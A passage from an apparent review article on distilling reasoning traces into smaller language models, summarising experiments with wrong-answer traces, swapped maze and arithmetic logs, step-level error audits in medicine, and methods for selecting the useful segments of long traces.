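Tian and colleagues make the strongest claim for wrong-answer traces, arguing that these prepare a student better for tests unlike its training data. They had Qwen3-8B answer mathematics problems and questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and built balanced sets of correct and wrong traces from each source. They then trained five students of 3 to 32 billion parameters for 20 passes over the data.

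After training on mathematics, students given correct traces scored an average of only 0.6 points higher on mathematics tests than students given traces that reached wrong answers. The students given wrong traces did better on other tests, by an average of 12.0 points on general knowledge and reasoning and 4.1 points on planning and medicine. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, started at 44.5% on the general tests and reached 51.4% with correct traces and 66.2% with wrong ones.

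The team attributes this to the variety of the errors. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, classified each wrong trace using a fixed list of error types, and the team counts nine main types with 22 recurring patterns. They argue that correct solutions resemble one another, so a student trained on them quickly settles on a narrow template, and that varied errors prevent this. The training loss fell more slowly at first on wrong traces, which fits this explanation.

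They also measured how uncertain the students were as they wrote. The entropy of the student's next-token prediction is

H = − Σᵥ p(v) log p(v)

where p(v) is the probability of each possible next token v. It is zero when the student is certain of the next token and grows as the probability spreads over more of them. While reasoning, students trained on wrong traces had about 36% higher entropy than students trained on correct ones. They also wrote more words such as "maybe", "wait" and "but", and fewer digits. Tian and colleagues take this as a sign that the students explore more possibilities before they commit to an answer.

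The labels raise a serious problem for this argument. Gemini assigned 2,599 of the 3,660 wrong mathematics traces, or 71%, to "Evaluation System" errors, which the team's prompt defined as cases where the reference answer was wrong or the checking program misread a correct answer. If Gemini was right, most of the "wrong" traces were not wrong. It found logical errors in only 195 of the 3,660 traces and calculation errors in 27. Tian and colleagues nevertheless read the distribution as evidence of how varied the errors are.

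The MMLU traces are a better test, because Gemini put only 23% of the wrong ones in that category and found logical errors in nearly half. Students trained on the wrong MMLU traces did better outside their training subject than students trained on correct ones, but by only 2.0 points on mathematics and 1.4 on planning and medicine. The larger advantage therefore came from the data with fewer confirmed errors, and may be due to the kinds of problem or forms of answer that the checking program could not handle. Problem difficulty may also explain the extra hesitation, since a teacher probably hesitates more on problems it finds hard.

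### Wrong solutions as preparation for reinforcement learning

In the experiments so far, the students learned only from a teacher's traces. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained students on wrong solutions before applying reinforcement learning. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

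After the same reinforcement learning, a small Qwen model reached about 60% on the game Countdown, while a Llama model of equal size reached only about 30%. The team noticed that Qwen already tended to check its results and drop approaches that failed, which Llama rarely did. They therefore had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that showed checking, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. When they trained Llama for five passes on 1,000 of these examples before reinforcement learning, it improved at least as much as Qwen.

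One version of the training set contained only solutions that failed to reach the target. Llama trained on this set did as well after reinforcement learning as Llama trained on correct solutions. The team also tried examples with no reasoning, and examples that replaced the reasoning with placeholder tokens of the same length. With these, Llama stayed at about 30% to 35%, so extra length alone did not help.

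This is good evidence that a repertoire of behaviours matters, but two features of the experiment made wrong solutions less likely to do harm. First, a failed attempt at Countdown may contain no false statements. If someone works out that 30 − 25 = 5 and 5 × 4 = 20, and then gives up, the arithmetic is correct and only the search has failed. Second, reinforcement learning later rewarded Llama for correct answers, which could have removed bad habits from the first stage. A student tested straight after imitation doesn't get that correction.

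### Better answers with worse steps

The comparisons between correct and wrong traces are based on students' final answers. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) also checked the reasoning steps, in medicine. They trained Qwen3-8B on traces written by a much larger DeepSeek model for questions in the style of the American medical licensing examination. As is usual in distillation, they kept only the traces in which the teacher chose the right option.

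The training raised accuracy on 1,273 test questions from 72.9% to 76.3% with one answer per question, and from 74.7% to 84.4% with a majority vote over 64 answers.

The team then split the written reasoning into steps and had another language model, Kimi-K2.6, judge each step separately. They gave the judge the question, the correct option and the step, and told it to ignore tone and look only for factual errors. Among the steps it labeled right or wrong, the share with errors rose from 30.6% before training to 50.3% after. The teacher's share was 17.3%.

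The share of faulty steps also rose, from 22.1% to 37.5%, on the 784 questions that the student answered correctly both before and after training, so wrong final answers do not account for the rise. For instance, a trace can wrongly rule out one disease and still end at the right answer because a later step supports that answer.

Accuracy could rise even as the student's medical claims became less reliable, because the student had already been choosing many of the right answers some of the time. After training, the majority vote changed from wrong to right on 159 questions and from right to wrong on 40. In 123 of the 159, the correct option had been the untrained student's second most common choice, so a modest shift between options was enough to change the result.

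The exact percentages depend on the judge, but the direction of the difference seems reliable. The gap remained when the team hid the correct answer from the judge, rewrote the steps to swap the two writing styles, or divided the text in other ways. A clinical expert also reviewed 150 steps without knowing which model had written each one, and found an error rate of 40.7% after training, compared with 27.4% before training and 2.4% in the teacher's steps.

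The effect does not appear everywhere. It was smaller in students with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The share of faulty steps hardly changed on grade-school science questions, and it fell in Mistral-7B, which knew much less medicine before training. On grade-school mathematics, the share rose from 6.7% to 11.3% with almost no change in accuracy, but the teacher's steps were already worse than the student's were before training. Jiang and colleagues think the risk is greatest when a short answer leaves most of the explanation unchecked and the student can copy an expert's style without the expert's knowledge.

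The audit includes no student trained on wrong-answer traces, so it cannot show whether such traces would make the steps even worse. It does mean equal accuracy in the earlier experiments does not guarantee equally sound reasoning.

### Whether to filter by answer

Filtering out traces with wrong answers seems to raise test scores less than its near-universal use suggests, and it can discard much of the data. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, keeping only correct traces meant discarding 54% of the teacher's traces. In *OpenCodeReasoning*, training on all 445,618 programs gave 54.1% on LiveCodeBench, against 47.0% for the 151,251 that passed their tests. Much of that difference may come from the size of the unfiltered set, but a developer who has already paid for the traces doesn't have to pay more to get the larger set.

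The filter also removes traces for hard problems, sometimes all of them. A developer can avoid this by sampling more attempts on the problems that the teacher usually fails, or by keeping some wrong traces for them. Keeping wrong traces makes most sense when correct ones are scarce, as in the experiment with 512. Tian and colleagues kept all the traces and gave more weight to those whose loss had fallen least since the previous pass. With this method, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 55.2% in mathematics, compared with 52.7% after ordinary training on the same mixture.

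Another common remedy is to show the teacher the correct answer and ask for reasoning that leads to it. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares such traces with ones that the same model wrote for the same problems without seeing the answer. The traces written with the answer passed the filter, but students learned much less from them. These traces tend to state the answer near the start and then justify it, so the student gets little practice in finding an answer. Traces that reach the right answer unaided can also differ in value, and *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces* (2026) investigates one possible cause, reasoning that continues after the answer is already well supported.

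Whether to train on traces with wrong answers also depends on whether people will read the student's reasoning or use it to train another model. Jiang and colleagues filtered out traces with wrong answers, but their student still wrote more false medical claims, so a developer in a field like medicine would have to check the reasoning steps as well.

Discarding traces with wrong answers could also matter a lot if a teacher misapplies the same rule every time, because those errors, unlike random digits, do not average out.

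## Tasks in which every step can be checked

Jiang and colleagues had to use another language model to judge each medical step, because no program can check ordinary written reasoning. Some researchers avoid this difficulty by using artificial problems. A program generates each problem with its correct working, in a format strict enough for another program to check every step the student model writes. The researchers can also train a student on wrong traces and know exactly what is wrong with them.

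In most of these experiments the student starts from random weights, so it has had no pretraining in which it could have seen similar problems. This makes the results easier to interpret, but it also makes the experiments less like distillation. They can't show whether traces elicit abilities that a pretrained model already has, because these students start with none. The students are also very small and train on hundreds of thousands of examples or more. Their traces are terse logs and derivations, without the expressions of doubt and changes of approach found in a long chain of thought.

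### Search logs for mazes

For *Beyond Semantics*, a team at Arizona State University trained models of about 380 million parameters to find a path through a maze on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. The teacher was A\*, a standard search algorithm. It keeps a list of cells that it has reached but not yet explored, and gives each cell n the score

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the number of moves from the start to the cell, and h(n) is the number of further moves it would take to reach the goal if there were no walls. The algorithm explores the cell with the lowest score, adds that cell's free neighbours to the list, and repeats until it reaches the goal.

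The trace is a log of these operations. Each entry gives the operation, the cell's two coordinates, g and h. Suppose a tiny maze has only four free cells, (1,1), (2,1), (3,1) and (1,2), and the path must go from (1,1) to (3,1). The log might run:

> create 1 1 c0 c2, close 1 1 c0 c2, create 2 1 c1 c1, create 1 2 c1 c3, close 2 1 c1 c1, create 3 1 c2 c0, close 3 1 c2 c0

"Create" adds a cell to the list, and "close" marks it as explored. The dead end at (1,2) has a score of 4, so the algorithm never explores it. The answer comes after the log: (1,1), (2,1), (3,1).

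A program checks a student's log by replaying it. The log fails if any step enters a wall, jumps to a cell that is not a neighbour, or closes a cell that is not on the list, or if the log leads to a different path from the one the student gives.

The team trained some students on 500,000 mazes with correct logs. For others, they swapped the logs between mazes, so each maze came with the search log from a different maze, followed by its own correct path. A swapped log keeps its format and internal order but has no connection to the problem. They trained one more student on paths alone.

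The training mazes were of two types. Wilson mazes, named after the algorithm that generates them, have no loops. In random-wall mazes, between 30% and 50% of the cells are walls. The test sets add two other types of loop-free maze, Kruskal and depth-first, and caves with open chambers. The table shows how often the student gave a legal path to the goal, as a percentage of 1,000 test mazes of each type.

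| Training mazes and logs | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, no log | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, correct logs | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, swapped logs | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls, correct logs | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls, swapped logs | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

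The students trained on swapped logs never wrote a valid log, yet they solved about as many Wilson mazes as the student trained on correct logs, and far more than the one trained without logs. The team also emphasises how well swapped logs worked on unfamiliar mazes. The Wilson results support this only weakly, since the one clear gain is from 0% to 11.7% on caves. The random-wall students differ by 33 points on caves, but by as much on the mazes they trained on, so the benefit is not specific to unfamiliar problems. The benefit itself seems real, since with a second random initialisation, swapped logs gave 86.8% on random-wall mazes and correct logs 64.9%.

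One likely reason is that correct logs are hard to write. Across the test mazes, the random-wall student trained on correct logs wrote an operation that the checker could not read in 31% of its logs, compared with 4% for the student trained on swapped logs. Such errors can make a student fail if it depends on its log, whereas a student trained on swapped logs has learned to find the path whatever the log contains.

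Even students trained only on correct logs sometimes found a correct path after an invalid log. A valid log preceded 97.7% of the Wilson student's correct paths on Wilson mazes, and 81.1% of the random-wall student's correct paths on random-wall mazes. When searches were longer, a larger share of correct paths followed invalid logs. In a separate experiment, a student trained on mazes with logs of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens solved 67.8% of new mazes in the same range, and 87.9% of its correct paths had valid logs. On mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it solved 16.2%, and 51.8% of its correct paths had valid logs.

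Reinforcement learning, which rewarded only the final path, did not reliably fix the logs. It raised the random-wall student's accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct paths with valid logs fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

Mixing correct and swapped logs gave lower accuracy than using either kind alone. In a smaller set of 50,000 Wilson mazes, swapping a quarter, a half or three quarters of the logs gave accuracies of 64.7%, 61.8% and 60.0%. Accuracy recovered when all the logs were swapped. The team concludes that a consistent pattern matters more than a correct one. A student trained on a mixture cannot predict whether the log it is writing will be useful for producing the path.

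### Arithmetic with known dependencies

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* repeats the swap with school arithmetic and gets a different result. The problems come from iGSM, a benchmark in which a program invents quantities that depend on one another. An example of this kind, much simplified, might be:

> Each bakery has 5 ovens. The number of trays in each oven is 4 more than the number of ovens in each bakery. Each kiosk has 5 lamps. How many trays does each bakery have?

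A correct trace gives each quantity a letter and works it out from earlier ones:

> Define bakery's ovens as b; so b = 5. Define oven's trays as t; so t = 4 + b = 4 + 5 = 9. Define bakery's trays as q; so q = b × t = 5 × 9 = 22.

All iGSM arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts. The last step is therefore correct, since 45 − 23 = 22. The problem takes three operations, and the lamps are not needed to solve it.

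A program checks that the trace defines each letter before using it, that each step uses the right quantities, that the arithmetic is right, and that the trace ends with the quantity in the question. If a student model added 4 to the number of lamps, it would still get 9 and then 22, but the trace would fail the check because the number of trays does not depend on the number of lamps.

The team trained models of 124 million parameters from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on problems with up to 23, using 4,096 test problems at each level. A model that always answered 0 would score about 15%, because a single zero carries through every later multiplication. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

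| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | Exactly 20 | Exactly 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| First 50% shuffled | 93.5 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
| All shuffled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
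| No trace | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

Within the training range, the student trained on swapped traces answered 82% of problems correctly, while the student that wrote no trace answered 88%. Most problems in that test were short, and both students could solve nearly all of those with four operations or fewer. On longer problems, their scores fell together, almost to the level of always answering 0. Although the 82% score looks similar to the maze result, swapped traces gave no benefit here at any length. Choosing swapped traces with the right number of operations made no difference.

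The student had come to routinely write text unrelated to the question before answering. When asked about the bones of sharks, it calculated quantities of canned peas and canned broth, all equal to zero, and then correctly answered 11. It went through the same canned goods before correctly answering 7 to a question about Gila monsters and skinks.

Shuffling did less harm than swapping when it affected only a small part of the trace. The team shuffled tokens, whereas Li and colleagues had shuffled whole steps. They put all the tokens in the first 10%, 30% or more of the sentences into random order and left later sentences intact. The student learned to write a scrambled opening followed by clean steps, so none of its traces passed the check. With 10% shuffled, it still did as well as the student trained on correct traces. Its 2-point lead on the hardest problems is not meaningful, since two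 students trained on correct traces differed by more than ten points there (58.0% against 47.3%).

The no-trace student's results may explain why a little shuffling was harmless. On a problem with 23 operations, 10% of the sentences can contain only the first two or three steps, which that student could do without writing anything down. The first 30% contains about seven steps. That is near the limit of what such a model can do unaided, since the no-trace student solved 94% of seven-operation problems but only 49% of those with eleven. At 15 operations, the student with 30% of sentences shuffled still scored 75%, against 25% with no trace, so the intact steps clearly helped.

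### Correct answers after invalid steps

The student trained only on correct iGSM traces rarely produced invalid traces on familiar problems. At 15 operations, 0.5% of its correct answers followed an invalid trace. At 23 operations, 31.6% did (750 of 2,376). Just over half of these invalid traces looked sound on their own and failed only when the checker compared them with the problem.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the student reached its answers some other way. In 234 of the 750 cases, a step used the wrong quantity or combined quantities wrongly but still produced the right value, as with the lamps. In another 119, a later multiplication by zero cancelled the mistake. Arithmetic modulo 23 produces many zeros, so mistakes are unusually likely to leave the answer unchanged. Fewer would probably do so in ordinary arithmetic.

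Validity was also still a good predictor of a correct answer. On the hardest problems, 94% of valid traces led to a correct answer, compared with 32% of invalid ones. The other 6% of valid traces could reach a wrong answer because the checker tests which quantities a step uses but not how it combines them.

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, trained pretrained students on traces with wrong steps, which makes their experiment closer to ordinary distillation. The students answered questions about a given passage. In one example, the passage lists the dates of a man's many jobs, and the student must say who else employed him while he worked at Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. A correct trace first gives the relation between the dates ("during") and then quotes the relevant fact, that he worked at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964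 to 1975. The wrong version has a wrong relation and an irrelevant fact but keeps the correct answer.

On these questions about dates, the small Qwen student scored 63.9% after training on wrong traces and 52.9% after training on correct ones. A small Llama student scored 45.6% and 39.6%, respectively. On a set of real search-engine queries, both students scored higher after training on correct traces, Qwen by 6.0 points and Llama by 4.8.

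The team also trained students on the answers alone, and those scores make the comparison between correct and wrong traces less informative. If a task hardly needs a trace, a student can ignore a wrong one with little loss of accuracy. On the questions about dates, Qwen scored 60.3% and Llama 44.7% with no trace, both better than with correct traces. On a third set, of simple reading puzzles, training on answers alone beat training on either kind of trace. Only Qwen on the search-engine queries gained much from traces, going from 3.4% to 26.3% with correct ones and 20.3% with wrong ones.

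On the search-engine queries, students trained on irrelevant facts quoted the right passage more often than those trained on correct traces, in 52.5% of cases against 40.6% for Qwen. This is surprising, because training on irrelevant facts should teach a student to quote irrelevant facts. Either the wrong traces were less wrong than intended, or the measure is too lenient. The results on the reading puzzles are clearer. After training on wrong traces, Qwen never found the right facts but answered 95.2% of the questions correctly.

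Bhambri and colleagues summarise their results by saying that correct traces led to correct solutions for only 28% of test problems. As worded, this is a share of all the test problems, including those where the student's trace was wrong, so it is not the chance that a correct trace leads to a correct answer.

### Why swapping worked in mazes and failed in arithmetic

The maze and arithmetic experiments disagree even on familiar problems. On the mazes students trained on, swapped logs raised their scores by more than 70 points compared with no log. On arithmetic within the training range, swapped traces lowered students' scores by 6 points. Any explanation of the disagreement therefore has to cover familiar problems as well as unfamiliar ones.

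Problem length probably accounts for part of it. The unfamiliar mazes had a different layout on the same grid, while the harder arithmetic problems needed more operations in sequence. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* suggests that a model can manage without a meaningful trace only if it can do the necessary sequential work internally. The maze experiments included longer searches, but only for students trained on correct logs. Students trained on swapped logs might have failed on longer searches too.

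Finding a path through a maze also suits parallel computation better than iGSM does. A model could work out which neighbouring cells connect, then join those links into longer stretches, doubling the length each time. A path of 64 moves would need only about six rounds. In iGSM, a step usually has to wait for the result of an earlier one. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* cites a 2024 experiment by Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, who replaced traces with meaningless filler tokens. Their models lost little accuracy on a task that splits into parallel parts, but the filler did not seem to replace step-by-step reasoning. A maze log of thousands of tokens could similarly give a student room for parallel computation, whatever the log contains. Nobody has tested this by training the maze students on strings of dots of the same length.

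Swapping in a trace from another problem also preserves more in maze tasks than in arithmetic. In a log from another maze, the coordinates still mean the same thing, each new cell is next to the one just explored, and the recorded path length rises by one with each move. A student that starts from random weights has to learn these rules, and predicting thousands of log entries is much better practice than predicting a short path. An arithmetic trace from another problem still teaches addition and multiplication modulo 23, but its quantities are unrelated to those in the question.

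The best evidence on this point is in an appendix to *Beyond Semantics*, which repeats the maze experiment with Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, using 50,000 Wilson mazes and logs written as English sentences. When trained on paths alone, without logs, Qwen3-8B solved 99.7% of new Wilson mazes, compared with 10% for the small model that was not pretrained. It solved 98.0% with swapped logs and 100% with correct logs. On depth-first mazes, it solved 78.2% with no logs, 76.6% with swapped logs and 99.3% with correct logs. On caves, the scores were 61.5% with no logs, 38.1% with swapped logs and 53.4% with correct logs.

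Swapped logs raised accuracy far above the untrained model's 1.3%, so the team considers these results largely consistent with the earlier ones. But training on paths alone raised accuracy just as much. Correct logs beat swapped logs on all five types of maze, and on the three loop-free types every correct path followed a valid log. When the student can write the logs properly, the maze results look much more like the arithmetic ones. The team notes that Qwen's pretraining data may have included mazes, in which case the model only had to learn the answer format.

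The Qwen result is more relevant to distillation. It also agrees with the damage experiment by Li and colleagues, in which a pretrained student got worse when all the steps in its training traces came from other problems. The small students that did well after training on swapped logs had to learn the whole task from their training set, unlike a model with billions of parameters that already knows school mathematics.

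### Whether a trace is a record of reasoning

Subbarao Kambhampati, a co-author of all three studies, draws a broader conclusion from this kind of work in *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026), which argues that researchers should stop treating traces as a record of a model's thoughts. A person's "aha" may mark a sudden change of mind, but when a model writes the word, the paper argues, the only difference at the next step is that the text it continues from is one token longer.

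They suggest thinking of a trace as an addition to the prompt. For a task T, there may be some added text A such that

P(correct | T + A) > P(correct | T)

and training teaches the model to produce such text for itself. Nothing in the inequality requires A to make sense to a human reader. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Kambhampati compares the process to mumbling to jog one's memory. His working hypothesis is that the model performs "approximate retrieval" from its training data, which he places between pattern matching and reasoning.

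The inequality also fits the opposite view, because a correct derivation makes a correct answer more likely too. On long iGSM problems, students trained on correct derivations did far better than those trained on swapped traces or no traces, although scrambling the first 10% of the sentences did no harm. Retrieval also poorly describes what the maze students did, since the test mazes were new and a path through one maze doesn't help with another. A student that writes a log for the wrong maze and then gives a legal path through the right one has worked out the path somewhere. The log is useless as a record of that work, but the computation inside the model may be sound.

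Other results do support caution about taking a trace at face value. Ye and colleagues, who designed iGSM, found that their students worked out only the quantities that a question needed, and took this as a sign of planning. But the students were largely imitating their training traces, which had the same property. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, when a student was trained on traces that worked out every quantity in the problem, only 40% of the student's own traces at 15 operations were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% before.

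Trace length is no better as a measure of effort. The Arizona State team trained a student model on Wilson mazes, then tested it on 100 trivial grids with no walls in the way. It solved five, and often kept writing until it reached the 32,000-token limit.

Traces that help a student model can be hard for people to follow. Bhambri and colleagues trained students on DeepSeek-R1's traces, summaries and explanations of those traces, and the short rule-made traces. The R1 traces gave the best accuracy for every student except Qwen3-8B. But when 100 people each rated one of the four kinds, R1's traces scored lowest for helping them understand the answer, at 3.3 out of 5, and the rule-made traces scored highest, at 4.9. Kambhampati and colleagues describe another study in which seeing a model's trace made people trust its answer more, whether or not the answer was right.

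Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes the opposite view. Discussing a proof that one of the company's models had found, he told Quanta Magazine that the model reasons as a human would and that anyone can read its chain of thought. OpenAI had released a rewritten summary, so readers could not check the original chain of thought.

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a trace need not have a meaning that people can read, and that any such meaning may be a coincidence of the training data. They do not claim that traces never mean anything, but they would rather have people verify the answer itself. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* is more cautious still and describes its conclusions as narrower than "chain-of-thought does not matter". It says that an invalid trace does not rule out useful reasoning inside the model, and that the study did not measure whether a trace reflects the computation behind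 an answer. It also warns against extending results from such small models directly to the most capable ones, whose traces would need their own tests on unfamiliar problems.

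## Which stretches of a trace carry the lesson

In the arithmetic experiments, scrambling the first tenth of every training trace did no harm, so some stretches evidently matter less than others. Knowing which ones matter would help explain what a student learns and would make training cheaper. Some researchers have looked for features of finished traces that correlate with correct answers. Others have trained students on selected parts of traces and measured the effect.

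### Measuring the shape of a trace

In *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built LCoT2Tree, a tool that turns a trace into a tree. The earlier trace that summed the numbers from 1 to 20 that are not multiples of 4 can serve as an example. Part A reached 170, part B fixed a missed multiple to get 150, and part C checked the correction. The tool uses a language model, DeepSeek-V3, and works in five stages.

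1. The model condenses the trace into a list of steps. Here they would be (1) add up all the numbers, (2) add up the multiples of 4, and (3) subtract.
2. The tool splits the trace into "thoughts" at phrases such as "Wait" and "Let me check", which gives A, B and C.
3. The model matches each thought to the steps it covers. A covers all three, while B and C cover steps 2 and 3.
4. The model labels each thought as continuing, exploring, backtracking or verifying. B backtracks and C verifies.
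5. The tool builds the tree. A becomes a chain of three nodes. B begins at step 2, which A has already passed, so the tool returns to the latest node at step 1 and starts a new branch there. C starts a third branch from the same node.

To test whether the shape of the tree predicts a right answer, the team collected 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong responses from each of five reasoning models on each of four benchmarks. They then trained a neural network to tell the two apart from the trees alone. Guessing would be right half the time. For DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, the tree predictor averaged 75.4% accuracy, compared with 69.8% for a predictor that used only the length of the trace. The tree improved accuracy most on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, from 60.0% to 72.4%. On programming problems, it added less than a percentage point.

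The team then looked at which parts of the trees led to predictions of failure. Wrong answers were associated with too much branching from one node, and also with too little, where the model jumped several steps ahead. The team also used the predictor to choose the best of ten responses to hard programming problems. Its choices were right 61.5% of the time, compared with 56.9% for choosing the shortest response. Those percentages are consistent with a test of 65 problems, in which case the difference would be three problems.

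Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, used three simpler measures. The first is length in characters. The second, the review ratio, is the share of characters in passages that check or restate earlier work without advancing it. A language model labels the passages, and it agreed with human labels 90% of the time. In the miniature, C is review, so the ratio is about 31%. For the third measure, another model draws the trace as a graph and marks the steps that the trace abandons:

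failed-step fraction = failed nodes / all nodes

If the miniature's graph had six nodes (the 210, the 40, the 170, the 60, the 150 and the check), the 40 and the 170 would be failed nodes, and their fraction of the total would be 2/6, or 33%.

The team gave ten reasoning models 16 attempts each at 300 competition problems and the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. Hard questions produce both longer traces and more errors, so length would look harmful even if it were not. To compare only attempts at the same question, the team subtracted each question's average from its measurements. In most models, shorter attempts and those with less review were more often right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception on mathematics, where it did better with more review. In all ten models, attempts with a lower failed-step fraction were more often right, on both mathematics and science.

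These correlations do not show that shortening a trace would help, since an attempt may be long because it is going badly. Feng and colleagues therefore tried two interventions. Choosing the one attempt out of 64 with the lowest failed-step fraction raised accuracy on the 2025 AIME by up to 10%. Cutting failed branches out of wrong traces also raised accuracy substantially, which suggests that a dead end still influences a model after the model has backtracked.

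Neither team trained a student on the traces it measured, and a feature that predicts right answers need not make a trace good to learn from. Students learned almost as much from traces with wrong answers as from traces with right ones. Dead ends waste space and mislead the model on a test, but in training they may be the student's only chance to see how to get out of one. Finding out whether models that branch widely make worse teachers would require training students on their traces.

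### Keeping the first half

Chen, Kothapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling the Essence*, cut traces short before training on them. They joined each problem, trace and final solution into one sequence and kept only the first part of its tokens. The sequences came from five public datasets, four written by DeepSeek-R1 and one by QwQ-32B-Preview. The main students were untuned Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and a larger Qwen3 model, with 8 or 32 billion, guided each one during training. The team compared half sequences with full ones in 30 settings, which covered the five datasets, three pairs of guide and student, and the AIME papers of 2024 and 2025.

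Students trained on the first half of each trace kept 91% of the accuracy of students trained on full traces, and took about half as long to train. The largest student, trained on the OpenThoughts dataset, scored 32.2% on the 2024 AIME with half traces and 33.5% with full ones. When trained on the Sky-T1 dataset, it scored 22.2% with half traces and 27.8% with full ones. The 91% figure includes accuracy the students had before this training, so the share of the gain they kept is smaller.

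The second half still helped, since full sequences gave the higher score in all 30 settings. The 91% also depends on an unusual loss. Half of it was the ordinary loss on the tokens in the dataset, and the other half rewarded the student for matching the probabilities that its guide, which had not written the traces, gave to every possible next token. In the one setting where the team tried the ordinary loss alone, cutting the sequences in half lowered the 2024 AIME score from 18.2% to 13.4%, so the student kept only 74% of its accuracy.

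The team suggests that the first half is enough because the trace has usually reached the answer by then. They used a language model to find the first correct derivation in 100 examples from each dataset, and on average it appeared between 41% and 56% of the way through the sequence. But its position does not predict very well how much accuracy students lose. The answer came latest in the Nemotron dataset, where students kept about 93% of their accuracy, and earliest in Synthetic-1, where they kept about 90%.

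Students trained on the first half of each trace did much better than those trained on the second half. This is a weak test of where the useful material lies, because students trained on the second half did not see the problem or the earlier working. A fairer test would keep the first half in context and compute the loss only on the second. The traces were also short, because the team excluded every example above 4,000 tokens, whereas DeepSeek's mathematics traces averaged about 6,100.

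### Choosing segments by their influence on the answer

Wang, Liu and Ren (2026), in *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*, chose parts from anywhere in the trace. They split each trace at phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", then estimated how much each token influenced the model's prediction of the correct answer. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a blank input x′ and moves gradually to the real input x, adding up how sensitive the prediction F is along the way:

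IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here i indexes the numbers that represent a token, and the sum over i is the token's influence. A positive value means the token makes the correct answer more likely.

Two measures then describe a segment of N tokens. Its strength is the sum of the absolute values of its tokens' influences, divided by √N. Its consistency is the absolute value of the signed sum, divided by the sum of the absolute values. A four-token segment with influences of 3, −1, 2 and −2 has a strength of 8/√4 = 4 and a consistency of 2/8 = 0.25. A segment with influences of 2, 2, 2 and 2 has the same strength but a consistency of 1.

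The team took the strongest segments until they accounted for 70% of the total strength, then dropped those with a consistency above 0.8. This left about a third of the segments and 45% of the tokens. The team argues that very consistent segments tend to be shallow, such as a restatement of the answer, while mixed ones contain deliberation. The student still received the whole trace, but only the chosen segments counted towards its loss.

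The training set was LIMO's 817 problems. The table gives results, averaged over six tests, for a 1.5-billion-parameter student that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's traces. With greedy decoding the model always picks the most probable next token, and with sampling it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so repeated attempts can differ.

| Training | Greedy accuracy | Greedy length | Sampled accuracy | Sampled length |
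|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the whole trace | 44.8 | 16,520 | 50.9 | 10,043 |
| Loss on a random third of segments | 45.1 | 15,138 | 50.8 | 10,117 |
| Loss up to the first correct answer | 46.2 | 15,238 | 51.0 | 9,492 |
| Loss on the chosen segments | 46.9 | 13,506 | 51.7 | 9,388 |
| Weakest segments deleted (about 30% of tokens) | 43.9 | 15,097 | 49.2 | 7,766 |
| Everything after the first correct answer deleted | 45.2 | 11,987 | 47.2 | 6,846 |

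Training on the chosen segments worked best, but with sampling, the less noisy measure, it beat ordinary training by less than a point. For the other two students, the gain was 0.3 and 1.6 points. The 2.1-point gain with greedy decoding is less certain because ordinary training scored 43.5 rather than 44.8 in another comparison in the same study.

The random third is the more surprising row, because a student that learned from arbitrary segments did as well as one that learned from everything. Most of the loss on a long trace therefore seems to be redundant. The full text is still needed, since deleting the weakest segments lowered sampled accuracy. Li and colleagues also found that deleting steps did damage.

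### Cutting what follows the answer

Deleting everything after the first correct answer lowered the score of Wang and colleagues' student model by about 3.5 points with sampling. *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces* reports the opposite effect from a similar cut. For 4,780 problems with correct traces, the researchers had a 27-billion-parameter language model mark the point where the answer already had enough support. They deleted the reasoning after that point and kept the final answer. The cut point varies from trace to trace, so the method doesn't keep a fixed fraction of each one.

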